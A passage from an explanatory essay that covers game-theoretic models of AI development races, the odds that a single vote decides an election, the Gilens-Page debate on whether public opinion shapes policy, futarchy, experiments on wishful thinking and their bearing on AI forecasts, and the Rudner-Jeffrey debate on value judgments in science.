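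Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but not always when each team knows only its own capability. In the table, the danger also rises when teams have more information, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take fewer precautions.

Like the two companies, the teams would do better if they all held back. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's average payoff in this model. With five teams, full enmity and all capabilities known, the average payoff is about 0.07. If every team took full precautions, each would have a one in five chance of winning safely, for an average payoff of 0.2.

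The teams in this model choose once and can't respond to each other, which matters a great deal for the result about information. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other. Both advance at the same speed until they stop for good, and only further development adds to the risk of disaster. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further, both stop by the point at which a firm would stop even if it believed its rival was standing still. At that point, a firm can therefore stop first, knowing that its rival will see this and stop too.

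If news of a stop travels slowly enough, however, racing until disaster strikes also becomes an equilibrium. And if each firm thinks it too likely that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can make things worse, because it gives each firm a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first is safe again.

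Their later model is about pacing, which means advancing no faster than safety research does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down, pause and resume, and disaster threatens only while the leading firm is ahead of safety. They find three cases:

- If the danger is low, firms that start level with safety can't sustain pacing.
- If it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
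- If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing whatever happens is not.

In one example, the rate of disaster has to be above 0.5 for pacing to be stable and above 1 to rule out constant racing. At 0.9, two firms that start level would each get 0.40 if both pace and 0.34 if both race. But if a firm slightly in the lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gets a little less than if it had kept racing too. So both firms may race because each expects the other to, even though both would prefer pacing.

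More patient firms find pacing easier to sustain, so how much they value the future affects the outcome. Secrecy makes pacing harder when the danger is intermediate, because a firm that can hide new systems until release can cheat and build a lasting lead before its rival responds. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, which concerns knowledge of a rival's strength. That knowledge gives a team a reason to take risks, but a firm that sees its rival holding back has a reason to do the same.

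These mathematical results assume that firms care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to society would find pacing easier. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. They responded to the opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This suggests that people's choices in a race depend on their position as well as their taste for risk, though a laboratory game can't show how a company's board would behave.

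### One vote among millions

Voting is a more orderly way to combine preferences, but it gives each person very little influence. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 American presidential election. Candidates win that election state by state, so a vote is decisive only if the voter's state is tied and the winner needs that state. The estimate is therefore a product:

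chance of deciding the election = chance that the state is needed × chance that it is tied if it is needed

If a state had a 1 in 100 chance of its electoral votes being needed to win, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a tie if they were, a vote there would have a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election. Gelman and colleagues estimated both probabilities for each state a week before the election, using forecasts based on the latest polls. A vote was most likely to matter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where its chance of deciding the election was about 1 in 10 million. The national average was 1 in 60 million.

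In *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that, for elections that aren't divided into states, the chance of one vote deciding the result can't be far below one divided by the number of voters unless the result is a foregone conclusion. He assumes only that the probabilities of the possible vote shares rise to a single peak and then fall.

Suppose a million people vote and the underdog has a 10% chance of winning. If the probability distribution over vote counts has a single peak, on the favourite's side, a tie is at least as likely as any particular result in which the underdog wins. There are about 500,000 such results and their probabilities add up to 10%, so the chance of a tie is at least about 1 in 5 million.

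Whether such a small chance is worth acting on depends on whose benefit the voter cares about. Suppose the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 330 million people, and one vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. The expected benefit of voting is then $550 if the voter counts everyone, but far less than a cent if they count only themselves.

### When a group has no consistent preference

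Even if everyone votes and every vote counts equally, there may be no outcome that "the people" prefer. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, pointed this out in the eighteenth century.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Park | School | Clinic |
| Ben | School | Clinic | Park |
| Cara | Clinic | Park | School |

Ann and Cara prefer the park to the school. Ann and Ben prefer the school to the clinic. Ben and Cara prefer the clinic to the park. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

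The order of voting then decides the result. If the group first votes between the park and the school, the park wins and then loses to the clinic. If it starts with the school and the clinic, the final winner is the park, and if it starts with the clinic and the park, the final winner is the school. Whoever chooses the order can get any of the three without changing anyone's mind, so predicting the outcome requires knowing the procedure as well as the preferences.

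### Does public opinion change policy?

Between elections, public opinion could still influence what governments do. The best-known attempt to measure this is a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income, recorded which side major interest groups took, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

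Support among middle earners predicted policy well when considered alone, with a coefficient of 0.64. When Gilens and Page added the preferences of affluent people and interest groups to the same statistical model, that coefficient fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence. On this view, middle earners often get what they want, but only because affluent people want the same things, so middle earners' preferences would predict what the government does without causing it.

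The two income groups' effects are hard to separate because the groups agree so often. The correlation between their preferences is 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page's correction for survey error. Bashir (2015) tested their method on simulated data and found that when middle earners' true coefficient was about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the method estimated it at essentially zero in over 20% of trials.

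Bashir also found that middle earners got their way in 47% of the 185 cases where the two groups were on opposite sides. That is evidence against the popular claim that the rich nearly always win, but it doesn't measure influence either, because middle earners more often wanted to keep things as they were, and most proposed changes in American politics fail, whoever supports them. Even when at least 80% of middle earners favoured a change, it happened only 47% of the time, compared with 52% when at least 80% of affluent people did. Changes that neither group favoured still happened 23% of the time.

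The political scientist Peter Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens disagreed in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*. He found that the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015) that this figure came from 5.1% of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed only about 20 policies in more than two decades.

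Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, makes a more basic criticism. In earlier work, Gilens had looked only at policies on which support among rich and poor differed by more than ten points. This restriction can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups disappears in the combined data.

| Kind of policy | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share adopted |
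|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent keener | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Affluent keener | 50% | 80% | 45% |
| Poor keener | 50% | 20% | 15% |
| Poor keener | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Within each kind of policy, 30 points more support among the poor goes with a 15-point higher chance of adoption. But when all four rows are combined, the chance is 30% whether 20%, 50% or 80% of the poor are in favour (averaging the two middle rows), so the poor seem to have no influence.

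Enns simulated data in which the poor and the affluent had exactly equal influence, then analysed them as Gilens had analysed his. The coefficients were −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as the 0.02 and 0.46 Gilens found in real data. When Enns allowed for the difference between the two kinds of policy, the coefficients from the real data became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

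This doesn't show that the poor have as much influence as the affluent. In the invented table, adoption rises steadily with support among the affluent, so the same numbers would appear if politicians listened only to them. When Enns ran further simulations in which policy followed only the affluent, the corrected method still produced a coefficient of 0.31 for the poor. He concludes that Gilens's data can't show which income group policy responds to.

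Enns therefore examined the public as a whole, whose views differ much more from those of interest groups. Public support predicted policy at least as well as business groups' positions. The coefficients were 3.11 and 2.37, a difference that could be due to chance. This is the better evidence that opinion matters, but it is still a correlation. Politicians can persuade the public to support what they already plan to do, and a crisis can change the minds of both.

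In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) asked Enns whether the political conclusion had really changed, since policies that the affluent like more than other people do are still more likely to pass. Enns replied that this may not be an advantage. In 1986, 17% of affluent people supported a cut to Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, but it counts as a policy the affluent liked more because 6% of the poor supported it. A better chance of passing such a cut is unlikely to please the 83% of affluent people who didn't support it. Gelman and Enns agreed that little can be learned from the data about the very rich, because an income at the 90th percentile is closer to that of two schoolteachers combined than to a billionaire's.

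### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

A vote for a policy reflects both what the voter wants and what the voter thinks the policy will do. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed separating the two in a system he calls futarchy, with the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Voters, through their representatives, would choose a measure of national welfare, which might combine income, health and leisure. Bets in prediction markets would then determine which policies are expected to raise it.

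Each proposal would have two markets. In one, traders bet on what welfare will be if the government adopts the policy, and in the other, on what it will be if the government doesn't. The government adopts the policy if the welfare forecast is clearly higher in the first market. Bets in the market for the rejected option are then cancelled and refunded.

Voting on values doesn't avoid Condorcet's problem, since Ann, Ben and Cara could disagree about income, health and leisure just as they did about the land. Another objection is that the markets estimate how well things will go *given that* the government adopts the policy, which may differ from how well they will go *because* it does.

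Suppose the economy is equally likely to turn out strong or weak, and welfare will be 100 if it is strong and 60 if it is weak. A prestigious building project would lower welfare by 5 either way. Traders expect the government to approve it with probability 0.8 if officials learn that the economy is strong, and 0.2 if they learn that it is weak. Approval is then a sign of a strong economy, and the correct market prices are:

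- If approved: 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 55 = 87
- If rejected: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68

The markets favour the project by 19 points, although it does harm. This happens because the decision reflects information that the traders don't yet have. Nobody has made a mistake or manipulated a price, and the result doesn't depend on prices influencing events.

This particular error would disappear if the government always followed the market prices and officials knew nothing that traders didn't. But traders may still expect later news to affect the decision. A more reliable remedy is to make some decisions by lottery and cancel all bets on the rest. A lottery is as likely to approve the project in a weak economy as in a strong one, so the prices would be 75 and 80, which differ by the true loss of 5.

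The lottery sometimes requires the government to adopt a policy that the markets predict will do harm, or drop one that they predict will do good. If the government used the lottery for only one decision in twenty, it would also cancel 95% of bets, which would give traders much less reason to find out what a policy would do.

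## How desire distorts estimates of probability

Futarchy would leave values to voters and beliefs to traders, but every voter and trader has both, and what people want may affect what they believe. Wishful thinking, or desirability bias, means judging an outcome more likely because one wants it. This is a causal claim, so it implies that the same person, with the same evidence, would have thought the outcome less likely if they had not wanted it. The distorted belief does not change the outcome's probability unless it changes what someone does, as confidence did for James's climber.

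### Why hopeful forecasts don't prove it

People who want an outcome usually expect it too. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) cites a survey from the 1932 American presidential election in which 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. For presidential elections between 1950 and 1982, correlations between people's voting intentions and their predictions of the winner ranged from 0.42 to 0.68. In another survey, 93% of more than 1,000 football fans predicted before the match that their team would win.

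Wishful thinking would produce figures like these, but so would several other things. A voter who hears that a candidate is thoughtful may like the candidate more and also expect other voters to. Someone may also start to support a candidate because they expect the candidate to win. And people who can influence an outcome have good reason to think it more likely if they want it. A runner who badly wants to win a race trains harder, so she is right to think her chances are better than if she didn't care. Most research on wishful thinking is therefore about events that the forecaster can't affect.

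Too much optimism doesn't prove that desire distorted an estimate. Even without wishing for an outcome, a roulette player may overrate a number because it hasn't come up for a while, and someone may underestimate their risk of a disease because nobody has told them what causes it. Desire can even make people less optimistic, if they prepare themselves for disappointment or worry that sounding confident will tempt fate.

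To isolate the effect of desire, researchers have to randomly assign which outcome each person wants, usually by promising money or a prize if it happens, and then compare the forecasts. In *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, Krizan and Windschitl (2009) searched thoroughly and found only 30 such studies, which they thought surprisingly few for such a popular idea.

### The standard model

Economists who model wishful thinking usually start with the probability that the evidence supports, called the prior, and tilt it towards better outcomes. In the best-known version, each state's prior is multiplied by the exponential of its utility, and the results are rescaled so that they add up to 1:

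distorted credence in a state = prior × e^(s × utility) ÷ the sum of the same product over all states

Suppose the strength of the bias, s, is 1, and a good outcome with a prior of 0.20 has a utility of 1, while the alternative has a utility of 0. The good outcome's weight is 0.20 × 2.718, or 0.544, and the alternative's is 0.80 × 1, or 0.80. Dividing 0.544 by the sum of the weights, 1.344, raises credence in the good outcome from 0.20 to about 0.40.

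The same wish raises a prior of 0.50 to 0.73, but a prior of 0.01 only to 0.03 and one of 0.99 to 0.996. In this model, desire shifts estimates most when the evidence is roughly balanced, and it can't make anyone believe something they had ruled out, because a prior of zero stays at zero.

Burgh and Melo (2024), in *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking*, derive the formula from a trade-off. False optimism brings the pleasure of looking forward to something good, which they measure by the expected utility calculated from the distorted belief. It also carries a penalty that grows as the belief moves away from the prior. If p is the distorted credence and q the prior, the usual measure of that distance is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the states, divided by s.

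In the example, an accurate person gets 0.20 from anticipation and incurs no penalty. Someone who raises their credence to 0.405 gets 0.405 minus a penalty of 0.109, for a net of about 0.30, the highest possible. Complete certainty would give 1 but carry a penalty of 1.61. Burgh and Melo also examine other measures of distance. Under some of these, a wishful thinker can assign zero probability to a bad outcome, or give some credence to the best outcome even if its prior was zero.

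Economists disagree about the downside of wishful thinking. Augias and Barreto (2022), in *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, treat it as the mental effort of managing one's memory, avoiding information or making up a story that supports the preferred belief. In an earlier model by Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker, the downside is the harm from decisions based on a false belief. If bad decisions are the downside, people should become more accurate when more depends on being right.

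In either case, distorted beliefs can alter choices. Suppose a person can take a guaranteed utility of 0.5 or a gamble that yields 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.4, so it is the worse option. But someone with a bias of strength 1 who considers taking it comes to believe they have a 64% chance of winning. Even after subtracting the psychological disutility of the distortion, they value the gamble at 0.52, so they take it.

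Augias and Barreto apply this to preventive medicine. Going without treatment gives the best possible result if the disease turns out to be mild, so it appeals to wishful thinkers, and information campaigns have more trouble persuading them to get treated. Their desire to be healthy can therefore make illness more likely, because it leads them to underrate the risk and skip treatment.

### Cards, beads and football teams

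The oldest experiments used packs of cards. In 1951 Rose Marks told children what share of the cards in a pack had pictures and asked whether they expected to draw one. When a tenth of the cards had pictures, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, but none did if it would lose them a point. Francis Irwin repeated the experiment with university students in 1953 and found a much smaller difference. Across all the packs, the students expected a marked card 61% of the time when it would win points and 48% of the time when it would lose them.

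The psychologist Julian Rotter doubted that such answers showed what people believed. He suggested that they might have said what they wanted to happen because they had nothing to gain from separating their hopes from their expectations. Later researchers paid people for correct predictions and still found the effect. But a yes-or-no prediction may not show how likely the person thinks the outcome is.

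In four experiments reported in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (Bar-Hillel and Budescu, 1995), people looked at a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and estimated the probability that a random draw would produce a given colour. Their estimates were no higher when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money.

In two more experiments, people read stories about rivals, such as parents fighting for custody of a child or firms bidding for a contract. Details that made one rival more appealing did not make readers think that rival more likely to win. Readers' estimates changed slightly only when they were promised money if a particular rival won. Finally, people estimated the probability that the Dow Jones share index would move by more than 20 points in a week. People who would win a prize if it did gave estimates no higher than people who would win one if it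 didn't.

Football fans are notorious for bias, so the World Cup offered a better chance of finding it. In *Predicting World Cup results* (2008), researchers promised people money if a randomly chosen team won its next game. They rated that team more likely to win than did people who would be paid if its opponent won. In a follow-up without money, the researchers only drew attention to one team, and people again thought that team more likely to win. The researchers concluded that attention might also explain the first result.

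Attention is the simpler explanation, but the follow-up doesn't rule out desire, because both could have contributed to the first result. A better test would make people lose money if the chosen team won. They would still pay attention to that team, so if attention were the whole explanation, they should still overestimate its chances.

Joachim Vosgerau has proposed a related explanation, that people mistake their excitement about an outcome for a sign that it is likely. On his account, a stake in an event can make it seem more likely, whether the event would be good or bad.

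Krizan and Windschitl combined the experiments in 2007 and found that the effect of desire depended heavily on the type of question. The table gives the average effects, with the effect on predictions converted from an odds ratio of 2.26 to standard deviations.

| Event | What people gave | Samples | People | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of chance | A prediction | 12 | 841 | 0.45 |
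| Game of chance | A probability or level of confidence | 9 | 286 | 0.01 |
| Contest, share index or similar | A probability or level of confidence | 5 | 409 | 0.20 |

An odds ratio of 2.26 is about the difference between 40% of people predicting an outcome and 60% doing so. The effect on probability estimates in games of chance was almost zero on average, but the studies varied. In one exception, people could win a hamburger by picking the right card from ten, and hungry people were more confident of picking it than people who had eaten. The effect of 0.20 for real-world events is small and comes from only five samples, with inconsistent results. Krizan and Windschitl found no experiments on yes-or-no predictions of such events.

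### Wishful guesses

*The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) reports five experiments on why desire affects predictions and probability estimates so differently. Participants predicted which of two marks would be on a card drawn from a pack of ten, knowing how many cards had each mark. Drawing one of the marks could win them $1, lose them $1 or make no difference, and they earned 25 cents for each correct prediction. A computer told them what the mark was worth, so the experimenter couldn't accidentally give them hints.

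Other participants answered trivia questions, such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise. They won or lost the dollar depending on which answer was true, regardless of which one they chose. The table shows how often people chose the answer tied to the dollar and, in the last row, the average probability they gave that answer.

| Task | Would win $1 | No stake | Would lose $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
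| Predict a card (first experiment) | 69% | 50% | 38% |
| Predict a card (second experiment) | 67% | 54% | 41% |
| Answer ordinary trivia questions | 58% | 54% | 52% |
| Answer almost impossible trivia questions | 48% | 43% | 31% |
| Say which card has been drawn | 72% | 48% | 38% |
| Give the probability for a drawn card | 53% | 50% | 48% |

The differences for ordinary trivia questions and for probabilities were small enough to be due to chance. The experiments were also small, with 15 to 39 people in each of the first four rows and 46 people split between the last two, though each person answered 30 questions. Attention can't explain the card predictions, because a possible loss draws attention just as a possible gain does, yet people predicted the losing mark less often than a mark with no stake.

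Windschitl and colleagues think people assess the evidence fairly realistically but guess in favour of what they want. Someone who knows that four cards in ten have a star can accept that a star is unlikely and still predict one, since it will come up 40% of the time. It is harder to give an answer to a trivia question when everything one knows points to a different answer. With trivia, the bias appeared clearly only when the questions gave people no basis for choosing, such as whether Paris established its police force in 1667 or 1676. If desire made the evidence itself look stronger, the bias should have been at least as large for trivia as for cards, because the evidence in trivia is vaguer than a count of cards.

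In the fifth experiment, 44 people used separate sliding scales to give a "statistical assessment" and a "hunch" for each card. The stakes affected only the hunches.

In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues showed 269 students the end of a close basketball game and promised them a chocolate bar if their randomly assigned team won. They stopped the video with ten seconds left and one team ahead by a point. When asked which team would win, 75% of students named their own, but only 49% did when asked which team was more likely to win.

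Logically, these questions should get the same answer, because anyone who thinks the red team is more likely to win should predict that it will. Both questions offered only two answers, so the difference can't come from the finer scale people normally use for probabilities. In a separate study, Park and colleagues found that people interpret a request for a prediction as more of an invitation to give a hunch. They also cite a study in which many oil-industry experts predicted that a well would succeed even though they had put its probability of success below 30%.

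A second contest, an obstacle race between two athletes, gave a less clear result. The 314 students saw pictures of the race in which one runner always had a slight lead. Who won determined whether the students would have an appealing or an unappealing task to do afterwards. The table shows how many expected the leader to win.

| Question | Students assigned the leader | Students assigned the runner-up |
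|---|---|---|
| Who will win? | 83% | 18% |
| Who is more likely to win? (two answers) | 85% | 56% |
| Who is more likely to win? (six-point scale) | 84% | 60% |

Predictions differed by 65 percentage points between the two groups, and judgments of likelihood differed by 29 and 24 points. Asking about likelihood therefore greatly reduced the bias but did not remove it. Nearly all the reduction came from students who had the runner-up, because students who had the leader wanted the outcome that the evidence favored.

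The guessing explanation also has a problem. If people indulge their wishes when an outcome feels like a matter of luck, making an event more random should increase the bias. Windschitl, Miller and colleagues tested this in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* by racing toy cars, some on smooth tracks and some on a board with bumps and posts that knocked the cars about unpredictably. Each of the 53 participants had a team and won points when its cars won.

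When the cars looked evenly matched, people predicted a win for the yellow car 75% of the time if yellow was their team and 43% if it wasn't. When yellow looked faster, the figures were 85% and 83%, so the bias was smaller when the evidence favoured one car, as expected. But the bias was about the same on both kinds of track, even though people recognised that the bumpy one involved far more luck. Adding more obstacles in a second study made no difference. Across the six studies in the series, the results did not support the idea that randomness increases wishful thinking, although one of the two types of task gave some evidence for it.

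### Shocks and losses

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments that gave people something to fear, whereas most laboratory experiments offer something to hope for. In the first, 60 people in Amsterdam wore electrodes on one wrist that could deliver a mild but painful shock. A striped pattern flashed on a screen for about a seventh of a second, and they had to say whether it tilted left or right.

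Before each trial, participants knew which tilt was dangerous. If that tilt appeared, they had a one-in-three chance of a shock within eight seconds, and if the other appeared, they were safe. Their answers didn't affect whether they were shocked. To earn as much as possible, they should therefore have reported what they saw, but they might have persuaded themselves that they had seen the safe pattern to feel less anxious. Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking as accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on dangerous ones. The dangerous tilt was sometimes left and sometimes right, so a general tendency to answer "left" wouldn't affect the result.

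People were less accurate when the pattern was dangerous. Carelessness caused by fear would not alone favour the safe answer, because people had the same warning before both kinds of pattern. Engelmann and colleagues also report evidence that people did not think their answers could prevent a shock. In the first experiment, participants gave both a choice and their confidence in it, and the results were similar for both, so this bias is not confined to guesses.

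Four online experiments replaced the shocks with money. After a "loss" pattern, people could lose part of an initial sum, and they were again worse at recognising that pattern. In the last experiment, with 600 people, the researchers described the same kind of outcome as either a loss or a gain, and found wishful thinking about losses but pessimism about gains.

Engelmann and colleagues had set out a model in which people weigh the comfort of a false belief against its costs. The predicted size of the bias is

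2σqZ ÷ (M + 2λ)

where σ is how prone the person is to anxiety, q is the probability of a shock after a dangerous pattern, Z is how bad the shock would be, M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is how hard it is to deceive oneself, which is greater when the evidence is clear. The bias should therefore grow when the evidence is more ambiguous or the threat is worse, and shrink when accuracy pays more.

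Only the prediction about ambiguity was well supported. Larger possible losses made people report more anxiety but did not significantly increase the bias. Raising the prize for a correct answer up to 200-fold did not reduce the bias in the first three experiments, although people took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder.

A larger prize did reduce the bias in the fourth experiment, in which people had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue and could count them. The bias fell among those who put in more effort and became more accurate. Money seems to reduce wishful thinking by getting people to collect better evidence when they can, rather than by making them interpret their evidence more honestly. This counts against the view that people keep track of how much a false belief will harm them.

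### Why the results differ

Desire has little effect when people have clear evidence and have to report what it implies. It has more effect when the evidence is balanced or unclear, or when people are asked for a hunch. Bar-Hillel and Budescu suggested that desire influences which evidence comes to mind, but not how people judge given evidence. That would explain why someone who can see a jar of beads gives an unbiased estimate, while someone thinking about a football match, with hundreds of facts to choose from, might not. It doesn't explain the results with striped patterns as easily, because everyone had the same brief glimpse of them. Desire may instead have affected what people thought they had seen.

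Fear of losses can't fully explain the stronger effect in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, because Bar-Hillel and Budescu also used losses and found no effect. Their participants, however, could inspect the colours and didn't have to wait for a shock.

The standard model fits some of these results. It implies that desire matters most at even odds, as it did in the card and car experiments. But it also implies that a wish multiplies the odds even when people have just been told what the odds are, and in that situation the probabilities people stated hardly changed. When Windschitl and colleagues asked for probabilities, a possible gain or loss of $1 shifted the average answer by about 2.5 percentage points. For an even chance, that is a bias of strength 0.1, a tenth of the strength that raised 0.20 to 0.40 in the earlier example. To fit all the experiments, the strength would have to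 vary with how clear the evidence is, and there is no general rule for how much.

### Liking what seems likely

People can also come to want what they expect. Krizan and Windschitl mention this as one reason why surveys of voters can't prove wishful thinking, and cite work by the psychologists Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost. Before the 2000 American presidential election, Kay and colleagues gave people different accounts of how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore were to win. Democrats and Republicans both rated a candidate's presidency as more desirable if they had read that it was more likely, even when the candidate belonged to the other party. People with no party showed little sign of this, perhaps because they had less need to reconcile themselves to the result.

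In 2018, Kristin Laurin tested a later stage of the same process by asking people for their views in the days just before and after a change took effect. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favorably once it was in force, and Americans viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favorably once he had taken office. This is weaker evidence than Kay and colleagues' experiment because other events in those few days could have changed people's opinions, but it is hard to see what else would have improved opinions of both the ban and the presidency.

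Hopes and expectations match whether people expect what they want or come to want what they expect, so the two effects are easy to confuse in a survey. If people who look forward to a new technology also expect it soon, their enthusiasm may have shortened their forecasts, or they may have decided to welcome something they thought they couldn't avoid. To find out which, researchers have to change either the desire or the expectation and see whether the other follows. Irwin changed what people wanted, and Kay and colleagues changed what they expected.

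### Hopes and fears in forecasts about AI

Forecasts about AI have several features that favoured wishful thinking in the experiments. The evidence is ambiguous, forecasters choose which parts to think about, and many have strong hopes or fears. But there is little direct evidence that these hopes and fears affect the forecasts.

*How We're Predicting AI*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, found no sign that people tend to predict advanced AI will arrive just before they can expect to die. Some had suspected that people who longed to see advanced AI, perhaps because it might extend their lives, would make such predictions. The paper used a collection of 95 dated predictions and compared the dates with how long the predictors could expect to live. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, among both experts and non-experts and in every decade.

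This counts against only one form of wishful thinking. A wish to see AI might move everyone's predicted dates ten years earlier without making them cluster near the end of each forecaster's life. Armstrong and Sotala also didn't know which forecasters wanted AI and which dreaded it. If the two groups erred in opposite directions, their errors could have cancelled out.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions about AI with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months tended to take between six and 18.

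In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company leaders' hype. His own forecasts were better than most, but his figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued were still too low.

These results refute the common complaint that hope had inflated forecasts of AI progress in general, at least for this period. They are weaker evidence about the effect of desire, since nobody measured what the forecasters wanted. Company leaders gave the most optimistic forecasts and had the most to gain from rapid progress, which is consistent with wishful thinking. But they also knew about unreleased models and, like the runner who trains harder, had some control over the outcome, so they had better reasons for optimism than outsiders did. Their public forecasts may also have differed from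 their beliefs, because optimism attracts investors.

The underestimates are just as hard to interpret. People who are afraid of AI might comfort themselves by thinking it is far off, as people waiting for a shock persuaded themselves they had seen the safe pattern. But superforecasters usually start from the past rate of change, which makes their forecasts too slow whenever change speeds up, whatever they feel about it. All the forecasts also covered the same 18 months, so a single unexpected acceleration could have made most of them wrong.

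Researchers could isolate the effect of desire by copying the World Cup study. They could promise a random half of a group of forecasters a prize if a model passes some test by a given date, promise the other half the same prize if it doesn't, and ask everyone for the probability that it will.

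## Whether belief and value can be measured apart

The experiments on wishful thinking relied on the assumption that people have an estimate of how likely an event is, separate from how much they want it, and that a carefully worded question can bring out that estimate. One reason to doubt this is that scientists may have to make value judgments before they can accept any claim as true. Another is that many combinations of belief and value explain the same choices equally well when choices are the only evidence.

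### Accepting a hypothesis

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that values are part of scientific method itself. He reasoned that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but we can accept less certainty that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction before they set it off.

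Richard Jeffrey, who later developed the decision theory that competes with Savage's, agreed that it matters how serious a mistake would be. But in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argues that scientists should only report the probabilities of hypotheses, not accept or reject them, and should leave other people to act on those probabilities.

His example is a lot of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A physician wants to give it to children and a veterinarian wants to give it to pet monkeys. Let r be the cost of using a contaminated lot divided by the cost of throwing away a good one. Using the lot then has the lower expected cost if the probability that it is good is above

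r ÷ (1 + r)

Suppose r is 999 for the physician and 9 for the veterinarian. The physician should use the vaccine only if it is at least 99.9% likely to be good, while 90% is enough for the veterinarian. If tests make it 99% likely to be good, the physician should reject it and the veterinarian should use it. The stakes change the threshold for acting, but the probability is 99% for both.

A scientist who simply announced that the lot was good, or that it wasn't, would mislead one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everyone wouldn't help, because the veterinarian would then throw away vaccine worth using. The problem is worse for scientific laws, which people rely on in many decisions with different stakes.

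Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, and so has made a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that accepting that hypothesis is no more a scientist's job than accepting any other. He admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and it doesn't resemble ordinary science, since textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

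Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of how they have to communicate their results. For example, an adviser whose credence is 89% may have to choose between the official labels "likely" and "very likely". That choice could reasonably depend partly on whether it is worse to alarm people or to reassure them too much, but this would affect the label and not the adviser's credence.

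Jeffrey also criticised a decision rule that lets values stand in for probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald had proposed that people who have no probabilities to go on should choose the policy whose worst result is least bad. In most cases, this amounts to assuming the probabilities least favourable to oneself, so a picnicker who follows the rule prepares for rain, while an umbrella seller prepares for sunshine. Jeffrey wrote that this rule and the rule of planning for the best case both presuppose "a great sensitivity on the part of Nature to human likes and dislikes". He still thought extreme caution might sometimes be wise, though he had no account of when.

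### Inferring beliefs from bets

Jeffrey's division of labour requires a probability that doesn't depend on the values of the person reporting it. People asked directly for a probability may answer carelessly or say what they hope will happen, as Rotter suspected of the people who predicted cards. Economists have generally preferred to infer beliefs from choices, a method they call revealed preference.

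The philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how to do this in stages:

1. Find an event that the person doesn't care about in itself, such as the toss of a coin, and offer two prizes, one for heads and one for tails. If the person never minds which prize goes with which side, their credence in heads must be 1/2.
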